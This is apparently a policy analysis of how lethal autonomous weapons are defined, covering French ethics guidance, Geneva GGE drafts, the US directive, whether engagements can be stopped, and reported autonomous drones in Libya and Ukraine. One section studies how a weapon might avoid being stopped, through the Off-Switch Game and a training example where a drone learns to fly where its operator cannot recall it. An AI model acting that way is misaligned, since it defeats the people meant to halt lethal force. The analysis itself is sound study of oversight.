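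A later text from the same body, the French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, adds that people should test, verify and approve AI systems for clearly defined uses, and review those checks as the systems change, as often as the stakes require. Engineers can do this for software they retrain between missions, but it would be difficult in flight. If the software changes every few minutes over a battlefield, either the review has to be automatic or the learning has to wait until the drone lands.

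So the most plausible reading is that a weapon may learn in flight and remain a PALWS if something reliably keeps the results within the commander's limits, though the committee never says this explicitly. Under that reading, the fleet in the example does not qualify as a PALWS, because nothing limited its error rate.

### Is "modifying its own programming" a contradiction?

The committee reports in a footnote that some experts consider a machine's ability to modify its own programming an oxymoron. They reason that a human would have had to make the modification possible, so the modification would itself be programmed. The committee holds a similar view, that people write even the rules that let a system disregard other rules.

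The objection also has a mathematical form. We can write online learning as *θ*(new) = *U*(*θ*(old), *d*), where *d* is the latest data and *U* is the update rule that engineers wrote. Because *U* doesn't change during the mission, we can combine it with the original policy into a single larger policy that uses the entire history of data to choose an action. That larger policy is fixed from launch to landing. Under this description, the fleet didn't change any rules when it lowered its threshold. It received more data and responded as its programming required, just as the drone did when it saw smoke on the road.

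This is mathematically correct, and it shows that the line between learning and merely reacting depends partly on how we describe the machine. The line is also unclear in practice for some existing AI models. For example, a large language model can pick up a new pattern from examples in its input while its stored numbers stay the same.

But "programmed" can mean two things in this objection. It can mean that a person made a change possible or that a person knew what the change would be, and the first does not imply the second. For example, an email filter that learns from what its owner deletes might, after a year, block messages from the owner's dentist. Its programmers wrote the update rule that made this possible, but they did not know it would happen. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that in military AI, engineers train machine-learning models rather than programming them,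 and the decision rules emerge from the training. If a system uses online learning, some of those rules emerge after its last test.

The objection is right about responsibility. Somebody chose to allow updates in flight, and somebody chose feedback that included missed tanks but not burnt lorries. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 also says that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Calling the term an oxymoron is a useful reply to anyone who wants to blame the drone, but it doesn't help the commander predict what the drone will hit.

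A weapon can follow its programming and still leave its framework, because the committee says that command sets the framework for each mission. A programmer may have permitted the drone to chase a column out of the valley, but the commander who drew the box did not. A rule that permits rule-breaking can therefore make sense, since a machine can follow one person's instructions while departing from another's. Someone could still object that software redraws the box under a rule that people wrote, so perhaps the real framework was always the largest area the software could reach, and no weapon could ever leave its framework by following its programming. But that argument derives the framework from the software instead of from the commander's orders.

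### Why the committee relies on safeguards

The committee does not count every weapon that can go beyond its specifications as a LAWS, because it thinks that overriding them may, in exceptional cases, bring a military advantage and be acceptable to command. If the armoured column left the box in the 38th minute and headed for a field hospital, for example, the commander would probably want the drone to follow.

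The committee concludes that the distinction between a PALWS and a LAWS must rest on technical or organisational safeguards and cannot depend solely on people using the weapon properly. It mentions devices, technical qualification and certification, and design features that prevent failures, misuse and the surrender of human prerogatives.

Under its guidelines, a PALWS should never be able to depart from its framework without intervention by the chain of command. In an urgent situation, the chain of command must receive an alert and explicitly validate any new framework, and it alone may change the targets of a mission in progress. In the valley, the drone would report that the column was leaving, and the commander would approve or refuse a larger box. If engineers removed the approval step and let the software enlarge the box on its own, the drone would become a LAWS. The sentence about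 overriding specifications could be read more loosely, as allowing software to make the exception by itself, but the guidelines make that reading hard to support.

It is sensible to draw the line at the approval step, because that step keeps a person in charge of the limits. Two drones on opposite sides of the line could have the same components and differ only in a few lines of code. A photograph or a test flight might not be enough to tell them apart, and a later software update could turn one into the other.

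The definition fails to cover unintended departures from the framework, because it requires a LAWS to be "programmed to be capable" of changing its rules beyond it. A programming error might shift the edge of the box by two kilometres. An enemy might feed the drone a false position or corrupt the data from which it learns, which the committee lists among the weaknesses of machine learning. Unplanned behaviour is a familiar problem outside weapons too. Software trained to score points in a video game has sometimes exploited a bug that yields points instead of playing as its designers intended.

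A drone that strayed for such reasons would not be a LAWS under the French definition. If it had no safeguards against failure, it would not be a PALWS either, because the committee's definition requires them. The committee would presumably refuse to let the French armed forces use such a drone, but has no name for it. The people in the village would face the same danger whether or not a programmer meant the drone to be able to leave the box.

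### What the Geneva experts wrote about mission parameters

The GGE's December draft includes a measure against systems that significantly modify their own mission parameters, through machine learning or otherwise. A state would fall short of this measure if the drone could redraw the box, whether that ability was deliberate or a mistake.

The draft does not define "mission parameters", but the term presumably means the limits that the draft asks users to set, such as target types and duration. If it covers only the limits as written in the order, the fleet complies, because its order never changed. But learning software would rarely rewrite a map coordinate or the words "tanks only"; it changes how the weapon applies them. The reference to machine learning would therefore add very little unless the measure also covered changes in how the weapon applies its limits. On that reading, the fleet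 is a good example of what states should prevent.

Two other provisions in the same draft may matter more for learning weapons. One prohibits the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. A commander who knows that the threshold will change, but not by how much, may be unable to anticipate and limit those effects. The other says that states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Lawyers can do this when engineers retrain the software in a workshop, but they would not have time if the weapon changed itself between one missile and the next.

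Some participants at a January 2026 consultation were worried about the word "significantly", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A few also pointed out that AI systems are continuously updated, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after modifications. The fleet shows why "significantly" causes trouble, because the same rise in its error rate sounds minor when described as four percentage points but large when described as fivefold.

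According to an automatic United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair said his revised draft used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. He was describing mainly stylistic changes to paragraph 37D, which was apparently the measure on mission parameters at the time. In legal usage, a material change is usually one that could affect somebody's decision. A workable test for the fleet would then be whether the commander would still have launched it if she had known that it would hit 49 other vehicles instead of 10.

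The adopted report probably kept the measure in some form. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegations to retain the chair's assurances that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey's last-day statement about parameters authorised beforehand referred to paragraph 36D and gave self-protection and navigation as examples of what a weapon could still do autonomously. Turkey would have had little reason to say this if the Group had dropped the measure. When the chair presented the report the following week, he told the United Nations meeting that it specified how people exercise control and judgement and included measures for this purpose.

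Navigation is an easy case, because finding a new route is replanning. Self-protection is harder. Suppose an anti-aircraft gun fires at the valley drone, whose order covers only armoured vehicles, and the drone fires a missile back. If the commander authorised return fire before launch, the drone has stayed within its parameters on Turkey's reading. If she did not, the software has added a new type of target during the attack.

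## What would it mean that an engagement cannot be terminated?

A weapon can stay within every limit its commander set and still be impossible to stop. Suppose the valley drone releases a missile at a troop carrier, and two seconds later the operator sees a bus pull up beside the carrier. The missile is heading for a permitted target in the permitted area, and it will kill the bus passengers unless someone can divert it. Governments that define fully autonomous weapons as ones that cannot be stopped seldom specify what people must be able to stop, or until when.

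### What is to be stopped

| Object | What stopping it means for the drone | What may still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One shot | The missile in the air turns away or destroys itself | The drone fires again at the same vehicle |
| One engagement | The drone gives up its attack on this vehicle | It goes on to the next vehicle |
| The mission | The drone attacks nothing more and flies home | A missile already in the air lands |
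| The weapon | Someone shuts the drone down | It falls out of the sky, perhaps onto the village |

An operator may be able to stop one of these and not another. If the missiles have no radio receiver, she can spare the rest of the column by ordering the drone home, but she can't stop a missile already fired at the bus.

Official definitions are vague on this point. The Dutch one refers to an attack that nobody can stop "once launched". In the valley, a drone that returns on command falls outside this definition if "launched" refers to the drone's take-off, but may fall inside it if "launched" refers to the missile's release, because the missile cannot be recalled. China's list of features referred in 2018 to a device that nobody could terminate, while the People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) refers to an operation. This may be only a change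 in wording, but switching off a device does not end an operation if its missile is still in flight.

### Why stopping fails

The oldest reason an engagement cannot be terminated is physical. An ordinary artillery shell has no receiver and no means of steering, so nothing the gunner does after firing affects where it lands.

Sometimes an engagement cannot be terminated because engineers left out a radio link they could have fitted. They may have done so to save money and weight, or because the link's transmissions would reveal the weapon's position. The valley drone built without a radio is an example.

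An operator can also lose the ability to stop a weapon that has a data link, because the enemy may jam the link or a hill may block the signal. What the weapon does then depends on the instructions people wrote for that case. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that the drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal. It also says that early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a munition that flies around before diving on its target, could keep pursuing a target an operator had selected even after the data link failed.

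Engineers could instead require the drone to receive a "continue" message every five seconds and to disarm itself when one fails to arrive. A jammed drone flying at 50 metres per second would then travel at most 250 metres before disarming. But any enemy with a jammer could disarm the whole fleet, so an army might prefer a weapon that carries on when jammed. People who build such a weapon have deliberately made it unstoppable under jamming, even if they would rather the situation never arose.

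Even when the link works, an operator cannot stop an attack that is over before she can respond. American planners expect this to become more common. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future.

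Finally, a system might act to avoid being stopped, for example by ignoring the command, disabling its receiver or flying where the signal cannot reach it. Only this cause is a new kind of problem. Armies have long used weapons that they could not recall, and the familiar remedies are to fire less readily, fit a better radio or detect the target earlier. Those remedies may fail against a system that works around them. Soldiers expect an enemy with a jammer to adapt in this way, but they don't expect it of their own equipment.

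### How long a person has

People can stop an attack only while this condition holds:

time left before impact > time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to act

Noticing begins when the fact that makes the attack wrong becomes visible, such as when the bus pulls up. Acting is what the weapon does in response, such as a missile turning far enough to miss. Suppose the operator takes four seconds to notice the bus and four to decide, the command takes one second to arrive, and the missile takes one second to turn away, for a total of 10 seconds. These figures are invented, and real ones would vary with the operator, the screen and the radio.

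Whether an operator can stop the same weapon may vary from one attack to the next. Suppose a munition dives at 50 metres per second and a recall takes 10 seconds. The munition covers 500 metres in that time, so the operator can recall it only until it is 500 metres from its target. If a bus appears when the munition is 400 metres away, it will hit in eight seconds, before a recall can take effect. If the dive begins at 400 metres, the operator can't recall the munition at any point in the dive.

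The required distance also grows with the number of weapons an operator must handle. Suppose three munitions dive at once and the operator spends eight seconds on each in turn. Her command to the third takes effect after 26 seconds, so that munition must still be more than 1,300 metres away. A single button that recalls all three would bring the distance back to 500 metres, but it would also cancel two attacks that may have been sound.

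Suppose a ship has a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The ship's radar detects an object 5 kilometres away, approaching at 600 metres per second. The object will arrive in 8.3 seconds, but the operator needs 10, so she cannot stop the gun from engaging it even if she suspects it is a friendly aircraft. She can only switch off the automatic mode to prevent the next engagement.

She has even less time than that, because the gun has to fire before the object arrives. If it opens fire when the object is 2 kilometres away, she has five seconds. She would have more than ten seconds only if the radar detected the object beyond 8 kilometres. Where that is impossible, the useful human decisions come earlier: whether to turn on the automatic mode, in which directions the gun may fire, and which aircraft it must ignore.

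The version of the valley drone that fires ten seconds after reporting its target may not be safer than the ship's gun, even though people chose the delay. An operator who needs all ten seconds to decide can't veto the shot in time, and if ten seconds is only her average, she will often need more. A longer delay would help her, but it would also give the vehicle time to disappear behind the trees.

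By this arithmetic, no weapon can be stopped in the last seconds before impact. China describes acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can suspend "at any time", which, read literally, would exclude every munition. A workable rule has to set how late a person must still be able to intervene, or accept some other limit instead.

### What the American directive requires

The American rules mostly set a different limit. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, the weapon must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement."

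The weapon itself has to carry out this rule, so the rule works without a radio. A drone that has found nothing after 40 minutes and cannot reach its operator can comply only by stopping. The rule limits how far an attack can spread, but it does not stop an individual shot within the permitted time and area, so it does not protect the passengers on the bus from that missile.

Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security think tank, pointed out that the limit on area was new, since the 2012 version limited only time. He also observed that the department had softened its requirement for testing and training measures, which once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

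The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions, and its ethical principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. But it does not require every autonomous weapon to let an operator stop an attack in progress. Weapons designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" form a subcategory called "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

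That wording accepts some damage, and the ship's gun shows why. The department exempts operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend ships, bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and aim only at objects such as missiles. People have the least time to react in these situations. The weapons qualify because an operator can override them, but the override may come too late for the first engagement, so it mainly protects against a run of mistakes. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea. It would be a poor one for a drone near a village, where the first mistake could be hitting the bus, and the department does limit the exemption to defence.

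The directive does not apply to mines or to unguided munitions such as the artillery shell. It also classes some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that soldiers' tactics make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the targets an operator has selected. So in American usage, a weapon that nobody can recall is not necessarily autonomous.

These rules may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and Just Security gives the deadline as 90 days. A week later the American senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned about a rapid update, and asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that limited operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 has stricter wording. It would require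 the department to include methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). "Intervention or termination" does not specify whether an operator must be able to stop the shot, the mission or the weapon.

### Mines, and what Geneva took from them

For decades, international law has regulated mines, which people cannot call back once they have laid them. The CCW's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft can stay active. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inert when an essential component, such as a battery, runs down. With both mechanisms, at most one activated mine in a thousand may still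 work after 120 days.

With a timer, nobody has to notice anything, decide anything or send a signal, so none of the delays in the time condition arises. But the timer does not respond to what is happening around the mine. The mine stays dangerous until the timer runs out, even if a family walks into the field, and then stops being dangerous even if the army still wants it there.

The deactivation measure in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 uses the same vocabulary. It joins timely deactivation by people and self-deactivation with "and/or", so a drone with no radio complies if it has a timer that shuts it off. The draft does not define "timely". The time condition suggests that it means early enough for the person responsible to prevent the harm in question, but a state could read it as early enough to prevent the next attack, and the ship's gun would meet that standard.

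It is unclear whether this measure remained in the report that the Group adopted in September 2026. The automatic United Nations transcript of the following week's meeting includes the chair's summary and Austria's complaint about deletions, but neither is enough to tell.

France's ethics committee recommended a weaker rule on deactivation but a stricter one on authority. Its guideline 17 calls for mechanisms that keep a partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS) under human control, including "emergency deactivation systems if necessary". The French Ministry of Defence text does not specify when they are necessary. A commander might reasonably decide that a munition that flies for 20 seconds doesn't need one, whereas a drone that loiters for 40 minutes gives people plenty of time to use one.

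Guideline 5 also reserves the power to cancel a mission for the chain of command. Taken literally, this conflicts with the American rule, which requires the weapon itself to break off the engagement. The two rules are compatible if a French commander orders the drone in advance to return when its time runs out, because the commander has then made the decision and the software only carries it out.

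### Would a machine have reason to avoid being stopped?

All these rules assume that the weapon will obey a stop command it receives. It might not, even if it has no instinct for survival. Suppose a drone's software picks whichever action it predicts will destroy the most tanks, and it can choose to ignore the radio. Ignoring the radio then scores higher whenever a recall is likely, because a drone on its way home destroys no tanks. Others have argued that an AI would have no reason to resist unless someone explicitly programmed it to preserve itself.

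*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this dispute as a game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action has some value *U* to the human, which she knows and the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to serve the human's values as well as it can, whatever they are.

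Suppose the action is firing at a vehicle. With probability 0.6 the vehicle is a tank and firing is worth +10. With probability 0.4 it is a bus and firing is worth −20.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a well-informed person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the person allows the good shot and blocks the bad one. The robot's incentive to leave the decision to her, which the paper writes as Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the next best option. With a rational human it is

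Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] Pr(*U* < 0)}.

The first term, the gain over switching off, is 6 here, and the second, the gain over acting immediately, is 8, so Δ is 6. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. In this model, the robot values its off switch because the human's use of it gives information about what she wants.

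Waiting is still better when the robot is confident, but the advantage is smaller. If the chance of a tank is 0.9, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9.

### When the result fails

The argument holds only if the robot pursues the human's values, is unsure what they are, and loses nothing by waiting. It also requires a human who knows the right answer and acts on it. Several of these assumptions are less likely to hold on a battlefield.

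To account for human error first, we assume that the operator makes the wrong choice in a fraction *e* of cases, blocking some attacks on tanks and allowing some on buses. If *p* is the probability that the target is a tank, the expected value of waiting is 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 20(1 − *p*)*e*. The table gives the error rate above which waiting is no longer the best option.

| Chance that the vehicle is a tank | Acting immediately | Waiting, with no human error | Waiting stops being best above an error rate of | The robot then |
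| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% | acts without her |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | acts without her |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% | acts without her |

The last row matches a proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot certain of a human's preferences has reason to defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The danger for a weapon is misplaced certainty. Under this model, a weapon whose recognition software misidentifies a vehicle with 0.99 confidence would bypass an operator who is right 97% of the time.

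The table assumes a constant error rate, but the paper makes the more favorable assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In its model, the chance of allowing the action is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a more erratic person. With *β* = 5, the operator allows 88% of the tank shots but fewer than 2% of the bus shots, and waiting in the original example is still worth about 5.1. This model may suit someone with time to think. An operator with five seconds and a blurred image is unlikely to make fewer mistakes just because the consequences are worse, so a constant error rate seems the better assumption for weapons.

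Later work generalizes the mathematics but does not remove this weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and human irrationality, and its main theorem shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem as a game in which one player's actions convey information to the other, and again warns that a robot too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to defer.

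Waiting also has a downside in combat. If the chance that the tank escapes lowers the value of waiting by 3 points, then in the 0.9 case waiting is worth 6 and acting immediately is worth 7. For the ship's gun, waiting 10 seconds means letting the missile hit. A machine that bypassed its operator in that case would be doing what the navy bought it to do. The harm would come from a machine that overestimated how much would be lost by waiting.

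Engineers have to make the off switch secure as well as available. In the game, a stop command is useful because whether it is sent depends on whether the action is good. If the enemy can forge the command, that is no longer true, and obeying it has no more value than reacting to a random fault. The American directive likewise requires protection against unauthorised people interfering with a weapon.

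### Avoiding the switch without meaning to

The valley drone is much simpler than the robot in the game. Its software doesn't estimate what its commander values. The drone can only turn, wait or release a missile, so the software never evaluates whether disabling the radio would be worthwhile.

Learning could still produce something similar. Suppose engineers train the software in simulation, giving it 10 points for each attack that destroys a tank and none for an attack that the operator calls off. In the open, the operator calls off 20% of attacks. Behind a ridge, where the signal is weak, she calls off only 5%. If every other attack succeeds, the open route averages 8 points and the ridge route 9.5, so training will favour the ridge. The drone learns to fly where the operator is less able to stop it, even though nobody wrote an instruction to avoid her and nothing in the software represents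 her.

Changing the score is harder than it looks, because if a called-off attack also earns 10 points, the software can score more by provoking a recall whenever it predicts a miss. The rule that disarms the drone when no "continue" message arrives works better. Messages don't reach the drone behind the ridge, so it cannot fire there and the route scores close to nothing. Training therefore favours staying in contact. But a commander who expects jamming would have to give up that protection to keep her drones able to attack.

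## Does any weapon in service meet the definition?

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, so some weapons in service meet the broad definition. Armed forces also use weapons that they cannot stop after launch. But nobody has published evidence of a weapon that changes its own framework of use.

For each weapon below, we can ask whether it selects and engages targets without an operator, whether it can change its framework of use, and whether the people who launched it can stop it.

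### Mines, ship guns and radar hunters

A naval mine on the seabed detects a passing ship by its magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure under its hull, and explodes when the readings match a stored pattern. Some mines count ships and let the first few pass, so a minesweeper can cross safely without making the route safe for the freighter behind it. The count is another input to a rule that stays the same. Nobody approves the explosion, and the crew that laid the mine usually can't stop it.

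The broad definition, read literally, covers this mine, although the French ethics committee calls it simple automation and the American directive excludes mines. In an article from The Verge, Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, says the line between automated and autonomous weapons has shifted over the decades. Rešlová reprints the article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook.

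The Phalanx is an American gun that many navies fit to warships as a last defence against missiles. Its radar searches the sky, its computer compares each object's speed and heading with preset criteria, and in automatic mode the gun fires at whatever meets them. In *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, Cottier (2023) counts at least 30 nations with human-supervised defensive systems of this kind. Their operators don't decide on each engagement. They know the criteria and can deactivate the weapon, though with a Phalanx perhaps too late to prevent the first burst.

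The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, looks like a cross between a missile and a small aircraft. Soldiers launch it from the ground towards an area where they expect air-defence radars. It can circle there for up to nine hours, searching for radar emissions, and it dives on any source it finds. The long flight time is useful because radar crews often switch off their radars to hide. The manufacturer's website calls the Harpy "an autonomous weapon for all weather", and the weapon's design supports that description. It is meant to catch radars that may be silent at launch, so its users can't always know which one it will hit.

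The Harpy also shows how much the risk of a mistake depends on the type of target. The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't be carrying a high-powered radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's Government of National Accord broke out of Tripoli and drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya described the fighting in a 548-page report. A few sentences in the report concern the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. Based on those sentences, newspapers around the world reported that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time.

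As quoted by Rešlová, the panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

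The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit which convoy. Pilots flying larger drones by remote control could have carried out all the attacks, and "remotely engaged" describes such attacks rather well. The sentence about connectivity describes how the munitions were set up. It doesn't establish that the link was off during any attack, or that nobody was watching.

The panel also did not say that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) both pointed this out soon after the headlines appeared. The panel's next paragraph does mention "significant casualties", but these were probably wrecked launchers from the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's forces. The Verge took them to be losses among those forces in general, but the preceding sentence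 is about the Pantsirs, and the casualties occurred "even when used in a passive electro-optical role", which describes a missile system.

According to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*, the Kargu's manufacturer, STM, said that the drone uses machine learning to classify objects and to select and engage targets, and that 20 of the drones can work together. The Verge quotes an STM text that lists vehicles and people among the possible targets. KPBS (2021) reported that operators can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. None of this shows which mode anyone used in Libya.

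Kallenborn thought the panel had "heavily" implied that the drones used machine learning in the attack. McDonald was more sceptical, and noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's reading is closer to what the panel wrote. The panel's account is decent evidence that one side had munitions that could attack without a link to an operator, but weak evidence that a machine chose a human target.

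### Drones that finish what an operator starts

Most of the AI drones in Ukraine need a person to pick the target. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the border village of Borysivka by a Bumblebee, a small Ukrainian quadcopter. Russian jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones there. The Bumblebee's navigator compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the target, a warehouse. The pilot then switched control to the software, and the drone dived. It lost its radio link near the ground but kept the warehouse in view and hit the outer wall.

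The crew chose the warehouse, so in American usage this was a semi-autonomous attack, even though nobody could have stopped it in the last seconds. UNIAN's *Ми створили монстра*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times, reports that Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 sorties by spring 2025 and have flown thousands more since. The figure of 1,000 comes from the manufacturer's documents and the later estimate from pilots, so neither is independent.

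Armies want this function because of jamming. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Small drones hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time when software steers the last stretch, compared with 10 to 20% without it. The spokeswoman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government body that supports military technology, says in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* that the operator locks onto a target and the AI then takes over.

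Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, went a little further toward full autonomy. People still designated the targets, but Ukraine's Security Service said that if a drone lost its signal, its software would follow a pre-planned route and trigger the warhead after reaching and identifying its target.

However, the difference between a weapon carrying out an operator's choice and making its own is shrinking. CSIS found that software that once recognised targets from 300 metres now recognises them from about a kilometre in combat. At that distance, a camera with the same angle of view covers about 11 times as much ground. An operator who hands over control at 300 metres has probably aimed at a particular vehicle, but at a kilometre may have aimed only at a line of trees.

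### Drones that choose for themselves

According to the CSIS study, no system on the Ukrainian battlefield independently finds, selects and engages targets. The Decoder summarized the study in April 2026, but the examples it cites from the study date from 2024. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) made a more limited claim, that neither side had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. In March 2026, the Reuters report *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) still called the weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza "semi-autonomous".

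Several later claims go further, and the evidence for them varies. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a test in which ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with on-board AI and struck without human input. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who may know what happened but also has reason to promote it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions Ukrainian quadcopters that killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024, but gives no checkable details.

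The Ukrainian Hornet is a better candidate. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. This sounds like the drone in the valley on a larger scale. Brown doesn't say whether an operator approves each target over a video link. If one does, the Hornet falls outside the broad category.

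Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, gave the clearest admission. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports that he told The New York Times that Ukraine had spent recent months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. He said it had attacked fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians. A minister can find out whether anyone approved his own side's strikes, so his statement is better evidence on that point than a foreign laboratory's inference from wreckage. His claim that no civilians died is harder to trust because Ukraine doesn't control the ground where the drones landed.

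Part of the disagreement is again about what the term means. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert says it is too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons because operators are still needed. He then describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, after which the drone loses contact and searches for its target on its own. If it also attacks without approval, it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

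### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is Russian. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Three days earlier, Levytska (2026) had quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*. He said that Russia was using an autonomous version of the Molniya there in large numbers.

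Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the New York Times investigation published that August and lists its evidence. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe that people programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software was to pick the final target, probably propane tanks. The table lists their clues and other possible explanations for each.

| What the investigators reported | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
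| --- | --- | --- |
| No antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody steered them by radio | A preset route, or control through a fibre-optic cable |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone could analyse camera images on board | Navigation, or tracking a target that a person had picked |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could find its way by landmarks | Navigation alone |
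| Code naming the types of object to attack | The software could choose a target near the station | The function existed but was not running on that flight |

Antena 3 concedes that a missing antenna alone proves nothing, since a drone can follow a preset route, but adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. That does not quite follow, because the drone could use the chip to compare the landscape with the stored images. A drone controlled through a glass fibre would not emit a radio signal either. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's warning that Russia is already testing a Molniya controlled this way, though investigators would presumably notice a spool of fibre in the wreckage.

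The code is therefore the strongest clue, and together with the missing antenna, it makes it hard to see how a person could have approved the final target. But nearly all of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and little of it has been independently confirmed. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones from the Russian tests, and Nvidia confirmed that photographs of those drones' modules showed a Jetson Orin. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her claim covers only Russian drones and civilian deaths.

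The drone also never reached its target. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* likewise says it could not manoeuvre around a building near the station. The public accounts don't establish whether the software had selected a propane tank by then. So in the best-documented case, a crash on the approach seems to have been the immediate cause of the deaths.

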